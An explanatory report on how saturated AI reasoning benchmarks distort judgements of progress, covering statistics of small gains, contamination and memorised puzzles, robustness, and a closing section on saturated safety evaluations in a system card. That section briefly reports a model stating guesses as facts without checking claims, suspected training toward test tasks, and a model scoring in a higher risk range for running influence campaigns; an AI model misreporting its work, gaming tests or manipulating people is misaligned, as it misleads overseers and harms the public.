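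The remaining headroom may be even smaller than 26 points, because much larger models are missing from public rankings of this test. In May 2026, LLM Stats listed nine models, with Gemma 4 31B first at 74.4%. The overall average was 29.2%, so the other eight averaged about 24%. The best models of late 2026 probably score well above 74.4%, but no published figure confirms this. The test still works well for small models, since the scores of the five Gemma 4 models span more than 50 points.

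SATBench had less headroom to begin with. The best score in 2025 was o4-mini's 89.4%, and all three models in the 2026 HyperLogic comparison scored between 97% and 98%. That comparison used a sample of 200 puzzles, and random selection would rarely move such a score by more than about two points, so it can't account for the difference. A larger share of easy puzzles in the sample could explain some of it, but the comparison doesn't report the mix of difficulties.

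ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, stayed hard for the shortest time. A few weeks after the announcement, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, figures repeated in ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. OpenAI's best score under the standard harness then rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. The ARC Prize results page also lists November scores of 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't list the harness for these two scores, so they are comparable with OpenAI's 100% only if they also come from adapted setups.

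A program that generates a test can also generate any amount of training data for it, and Liang and colleagues recommend their own pipeline for this purpose. Training on such data can greatly raise a model's score without improving its logic elsewhere, as happened with Qwen2-7B on LogicBench. But the makers of such a test can also produce larger or stranger puzzles whenever they need them. HyperLogic's team can do the same by changing the instructions that tell the agents how to harden a problem. If the new puzzles only require a longer search, though, they may mostly test token limits and access to code.

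### Is the classic format used up?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe for reasoning tests no longer works. In that recipe, problems consist only of text, experts can solve them in a few hours and do better than models, and the answers are easy to grade. Epoch AI's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for a long time but is now saturated. It recommends giving up at least one part of the recipe:

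- **Text only.** Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, then asked models at which step of the manual each part is first used. The best models got about 40%, while people seem to need well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** A model could play many rounds of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering and try to improve, or write a C compiler as good as the common ones.
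- **Easy grading.** People could judge the work as they judge each other's. The official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad already did this for AI solutions.
- **Human superiority.** Models could attempt mathematics problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

A later result supports the diagnosis. Epoch AI's own FrontierMath uses text problems with answers that a program can check, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. If problems that difficult stayed hard for little more than a year, making text problems harder is unlikely to restore headroom for long.

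HyperLogic is the best counterexample so far. It has only text problems with definite answers, appeared after Epoch AI's article, and still separated models that were nearly tied on older tests. But HyperLogic doesn't report human performance, so it's unclear whether experts could solve the problems in a few hours. It also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any later model, and GPT-5.6 Sol already got 92.6% of the sub-questions right.

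Tests that go beyond text and short answers may not stay hard much longer than older ones. Epoch AI describes ARC-AGI as arguably a multimodal test, and ARC-AGI-3 also requires long sequences of moves. Four months after the article, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness.

The alternatives also make measurement harder. Long tasks and human judges are expensive, so such tests tend to be small. With 25 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is 10 points, and disagreement between judges adds to it. The Olympiad had grading rules refined over decades, which few other fields have. On unsolved problems, nobody knows the best possible result, so headroom can't be measured. If every model fails, the test can't show which one came closest.

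Epoch AI doesn't want to abandon reasoning tests. When a model fails at a long practical task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly, misread the request or used a tool wrongly. Short problems that isolate one skill can help find the cause, but only if they are hard enough that the model fails some.

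## How missing headroom distorts judgements about improvement

When a test has little headroom left, a real improvement barely changes the score, and researchers can mistake it for no improvement. They can also mistake gains that come from familiar questions for better reasoning. Both errors can affect which training method a developer keeps and how a laboratory judges the risks of a new model.

### How a gain shrinks near the top

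The odds of a right answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. At 95%, the odds are 19, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 28.5, or a score of 28.5/29.5 = 96.6%. The same improvement in the odds therefore raises a score of 50% by 10 points and a score of 95% by 1.6 points.

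The last column of this table shows how many questions each of two models would have to answer for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors:

| Score before | Score after | Gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 190 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points | 330 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points | 620 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 1,200 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points | 5,800 |

BBH has enough questions to detect the gain from 95% to 96.6%. Over 6,511 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.35 points, so the gain is 4.6 standard errors. The *HyperLogic* comparison used a sample of 200 for each older test. At that size, the standard error is 2.0 points and the same gain is only 0.8 standard errors. It would be statistically significant only about one time in eight.

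Researchers sometimes treat differences far below this limit as meaningful. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on several logic datasets and marked each change in score as an improvement or a degradation. Training on FOLIO raised the FOLIO score from 60.78% to 61.27%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 204 questions, on which the improvement would be one more correct answer.

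### Comparing models question by question

The figures above treat the two models' errors as independent. Miller's question-by-question comparison needs fewer questions, because those that both models get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Let b be the share of questions that only the new model gets right and c the share that only the old one gets right. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

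√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

If the new model fixes 2.6% of the questions and breaks 1.0%, the gain is again 1.6 points, but about 540 questions are enough, less than half as many as before.

Even with this, a sample of 200 is too small to detect a gain of 1.6 points. If the models are equally good, each question on which they disagree is like a coin toss, so the new model needs at least six wins, even with no losses, for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A gain of 1.6 points is only about three questions out of 200. At that rate, it would take about 370 questions to produce six wins with no losses.

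### Is log-odds the right scale?

Researchers often take the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount. The gains from 50% to 60% and from 95% to 96.6% each add about 0.4. One can object that this scale is also a choice, since the second gain is smaller in percentage points but larger in the share of errors removed. The first model removes a fifth of its mistakes, and the second removes almost a third.

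An improvement on a given test shows up as a higher score on all three scales, so the choice of scale matters only when comparing the sizes of gains from different starting points. Log-odds have some justification for that comparison, because item response models measure ability in these units. In such a model, the same rise in ability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every problem with the same discrimination.

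A whole test doesn't follow this rule exactly, because it mixes easy and hard problems. If 95% of the questions are trivial and a model solves the rest one time in a thousand, multiplying its odds of success by 1.5 on every question leaves its score at about 95%. A claim that one gain is larger than another is therefore safest when it holds on several scales. Sometimes the purpose of the comparison determines which scale to use. Points are the natural unit if every right answer is equally valuable, while errors are more natural if each mistake has serious consequences.

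### False null results

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate 35 kinds of logic task and check the answers, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models on these tasks. The table compares their larger model with two models of the same size, one instruction-tuned by Qwen's developer and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

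| Model | BBH | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.5% | 17.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.3% | 19.2% |
| SynLogic-32B | 85.8% | 25.5% |

A team that tested only on BBH could easily have concluded that the logic training hardly helps. SynLogic-32B leads the instruction-tuned model by 1.3 points on BBH. That gap is 2.1 standard errors on the full test, but it would be too small to detect in a sample of 200 questions. On the harder test, SynLogic-32B leads by 8.0 points.

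How much of this contrast comes from compression depends on how improvement is measured. SynLogic-32B makes 8% fewer errors than the instruction-tuned model on BBH and 10% fewer on the harder test, which is nearly the same. But its odds of answering correctly are 1.11 times the instruction-tuned model's on BBH and 1.61 times on the harder test. A ratio of 1.61 on BBH would have given it a score of 89.8% there.

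R1-Distill beats SynLogic-32B by 2.5 points on BBH but loses to it by 6.3 points on the harder test. Missing headroom can make two models' scores look alike, but it can't explain why the ranking reverses. The two tests must measure partly different skills, or one of the models was better prepared for one of them.

### Do small models gain more?

Suppose the same training multiplies two models' odds of answering correctly by 1.5. A small model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10 points, and a large one that starts at 95% gains 1.6. A developer may conclude that the method works mainly for small models, although the two improvements are equal in log-odds.

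The SynLogic results show how much such a conclusion can depend on the test. These are the trained models' leads over the instruction-tuned versions of the same size:

| Size | BBH | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +3.8 points | −4.4 points |
| 32 billion parameters | +1.3 points | +8.0 points |

On BBH the small model seems to benefit more, and on the harder test only the large one benefits, but neither figure for the small model is reliable. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual grading program had missed many right answers from the small instruction-tuned model because it searched for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is". With a clearer prompt and looser matching, that model's score without worked examples rose from 62.7% to 65.9%, which cut SynLogic's lead from 3.8 points to 0.6. With three worked examples it scored 70.4%, above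 SynLogic's 66.5%.

The loss of 4.4 points on the harder test may not mean much either. He and colleagues calculated that picking a random answer from the same task would score 8.8%, and that always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. The small models' 12.4% and 8.0% are in or below this range, so the models may differ only in how they guess. Liu and colleagues also trained the small model on easier puzzles than the larger one. Their results therefore can't show which size gains more from this training.

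### Progress that seems to stall

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test, and each new generation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. The next five generations would score 93.1%, 95.3%, 96.8%, 97.9% and 98.6%. The gains shrink from 3.1 points to 0.7, so a chart of the scores would level off even though each generation improves the odds by the same factor. Errors in the answer key would flatten the curve further.

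A flat curve is evidence of a real stall only if the test still has valid problems that models haven't solved and scores on other tests level off too. The tie between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V3.2 base models on BBH doesn't meet this standard, because V4-Pro scores 8 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Indices that combine many tests help, since harder tests can still show improvement after scores on easier ones saturate.

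### When 99% is not enough

A difference of less than one point on a test can become a large difference on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and errors are independent and uncorrected, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 90% of the time. Developers may nonetheless treat a skill as mastered when a model scores 99% on a test of it, which can be reasonable if people use the skill once at a time and check the result.

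Ordinary tests can hardly measure such small error rates. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, a model has to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake. BBH is long enough for this, but 1.5% of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues audited were faulty, which is fifteen times the 0.1% threshold.

### Gains from similar data and leaked answers

A score can also rise more than the skill it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues took some of their 35 training tasks from BBH and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They wrote their own generators for nearly all the tasks and checked that no training example was identical to a test question. This rules out memorised questions as the reason for a higher score, but not practice on the same kinds of puzzle.

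Results on other tests suggest that such practice explains part of the gain. SynLogic-32B beats R1-Distill on BIG-Bench Extra Hard but trails it on BBH, on the logic test KOR-Bench and on all three mathematics tests in the comparison. It does no better than the instruction-tuned model on two of those mathematics tests, but leads it by 7.5 points on KOR-Bench, so the training improved results on more than one test. The most extreme case remains Qwen2-7B, which beat much stronger models on LogicBench after training on LogicBench's training set.

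He and colleagues used less material from the tests. They showed a language model one problem from each BBH task, asked it for keywords, and used these to guide the creation of new training tasks. Several keywords, including "Boolean Evaluation" and "Date Calculation", still closely match BBH tasks. After training on the new tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BBH. It also rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, so the BBH gain probably doesn't come only from practising for BBH.

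If a model has memorised a share f of a test's answers through leaks and would otherwise score s, its score is s + f(1 − s). Memorising 10% of the answers adds 5 points to a score of 50% but only half a point to a score of 95%. Half a point can still change which model ranks first when the top scores are close.

Testers can look for leaks by giving a model the beginning of a question and asking it to continue. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 well-known riddles. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and those that reproduced more also solved more (rank correlation 0.88). The check can miss leaks, since a model may have memorized an answer but not the exact wording of the question.

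### Tests that are too hard

A test on which nearly every question is too hard can miss improvements, just as a saturated one can. He et al. trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. In the first, programs checked whether each answer met the puzzle's requirements. In the second, a program computed a reference answer, and in the third, a language model wrote the reference answer.

| Source of the training signal | BBH | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
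|---|---|---|
| Program that checks answers | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Answer computed by a program | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Answer written by a language model | 68.8% | 14.3% |

On BBH, the methods that use programs are more than 6 points ahead. On the harder test, all three methods score within half a point of each other and barely above the 13.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. BBH is therefore the better test for choosing between these methods, even though it is too easy for frontier models.

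Low scores also make relative gains look impressive. The abstract of *ReSyn* highlights a 27% relative improvement on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%. The relative improvement on BBH was only 14%, but the gain was three times as large in points and also larger in log-odds. Still, the gain on BIG-Bench Extra Hard was real on some tasks, which the average doesn't show. In question-by-question comparisons, the trained model was significantly ahead on 6 of the 23 tasks and behind on one.

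A test can be too easy and too hard at once if its difficulty levels are too far apart. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5 logic puzzles of four sizes, with five puzzles of each kind and size. On ten of the 21 kinds, GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial puzzles, 38 easy ones, 33 normal ones and 4 hard ones. It solved either all five puzzles or none in 35 of these 40 combinations of kind and size, so only the other five would have room to show both a small improvement and a small decline. GPT-5's score on one kind of puzzle also rose from 0 out of 5 at the easy size to 5 out of 5 at the normal size, which looks more like a formatting or grading fault than a gap in reasoning.

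### Weaknesses behind high scores

Some tests let the tester adjust the length of a problem without changing the basic task. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated logical formulas and asked which of four assignments of "true" and "false" makes the formula true, so guessing would score 25%. A formula's depth is its number of levels of nesting.

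| Depth | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 80% | 78% | 28% | 37% | 38% |
| 12 | 43% | 38% | 38% | 33% | 25% |

The five models look equally good at depth 4 and nearly equally bad at depth 12, but depth 8 separates the two reasoning models from the rest by 40 points or more. A tester who stopped at depth 4 would have thought all five had mastered the task. Malek and colleagues generally used about 20 problems per setting, so individual scores could be off by 20 points, but the overall pattern is too large to be luck.

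They argue that longer problems are more tedious rather than more difficult, and that small errors at each step add up. That fits the results, but the deep formulas take a lot of work. If every operator joins two statements, each extra level doubles the length, so a formula of depth 12 can be 256 times as long as one of depth 4. Most people would make mistakes on it without a computer.

Malek and colleagues also made 97 famous puzzles trivial with small edits. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair up and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the originals but 74.2% of the easy versions, and GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%.

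To test whether memorization caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions with new settings, such as football fans instead of chameleons. Every model's score rose, by 5 to 19 points, so the familiar wording had caused some of the errors. But o1 still got only 59% right, so either it has another weakness or some of these questions are less obvious than intended.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues altered their 30 riddles so that the obvious answer is correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the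 altered riddles. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles.

People and models had almost the same overall average, at 66% and 68%, so a single score would have hidden the contrast. Memorisation seems to have caused part of it, because the better models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to get the original right and the altered version wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar result for eleven models, which were nearly perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

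The riddle study probably overstates the weakness of current products. All nine models had their extended reasoning switched off, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The words "How is this possible?" also suggest a trick where there is none. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right overall, so the weakness is not universal even without extended reasoning.

### Does robustness come with accuracy?

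Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, asking each question in 24 ways that kept its meaning. For example, they changed the wording, the number of worked examples or the temperature, or added random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

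Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, which tests whether models can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust once they master a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

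Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time in each of the 24 versions can't change its answer very often. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this with a baseline that assumes errors are independent across versions, which gives a consistency of only 33% to 54% on IMDB. But models tend to miss the same questions however they are phrased, so almost any real model would beat that baseline.

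In their results, two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were also within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger model was fully consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Measuring consistency can reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't, which is a reason to keep measuring it on saturated tests.

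The findings about altered puzzles are compatible with this study, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed how they asked a question and kept the answer the same, while an altered riddle has a new answer. A model that gives the memorised solution to every version of the chameleon puzzle would be perfectly robust by their measure but would fail when the number of purple chameleons changes. High accuracy is good evidence that a model can handle new wording, but much weaker evidence that it will detect when the problem itself has changed.

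### When a safety evaluation saturates

AI developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and these tests can run out of headroom too. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one case. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically speeds up progress.

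Anthropic used to test for this partly with automated research tasks. A low score was informative, because a model that fails such tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher. But recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, and a high score doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. Anthropic therefore didn't run these tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied on other evidence:

- **Daily use.** Staff used the model extensively in their own work and judged that it wasn't close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. It often stated guesses as facts and failed to check important claims. Anthropic calls this the most significant factor in its decision.
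- **A harder internal test.** CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks for the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.
- **A combined index.** Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index put the model at 162.0, in line with the recent trend.
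- **The speed of research.** Internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, but many of them are secret.
- **Outside testing.** The independent evaluator METR found the model impressive at a task with constant, clear feedback, though it suspected that training had targeted similar tasks. On the two evaluations that needed the most judgement, the model was below expert level.

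Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't cross the threshold. All five kinds of evidence support this, but none replaces a test with a clear pass mark that outsiders can repeat. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. CoBench still has headroom, but Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on it, while staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The index's 95% interval, 158.2 to 169.0, leaves the upper limit of the model's ability especially uncertain, as does Epoch AI's own version. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its low risk rating than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

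Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, had already objected to the same approach in that model's system card, complaining that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that he saw no sign of a fix. The word "vibes" undersells months of observation by people who know the work, but their impressions are hard to compare between models and could miss a gradual change.

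Saturation can also make a worrying result harder to interpret. When tested on running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Both are fair reasons to doubt the result, but they don't settle whether the model has reached that tier.

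More detailed scoring restored some headroom in Anthropic's measurements of hacking skills. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's statement, in the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, that existing cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. The card for Mythos 5.1 uses the newer ExploitBench, which splits an attack on a web browser's code into 16 measurable achievements instead of recording only success or failure. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 achievements per attempt, which leaves room for a stronger model to score higher.
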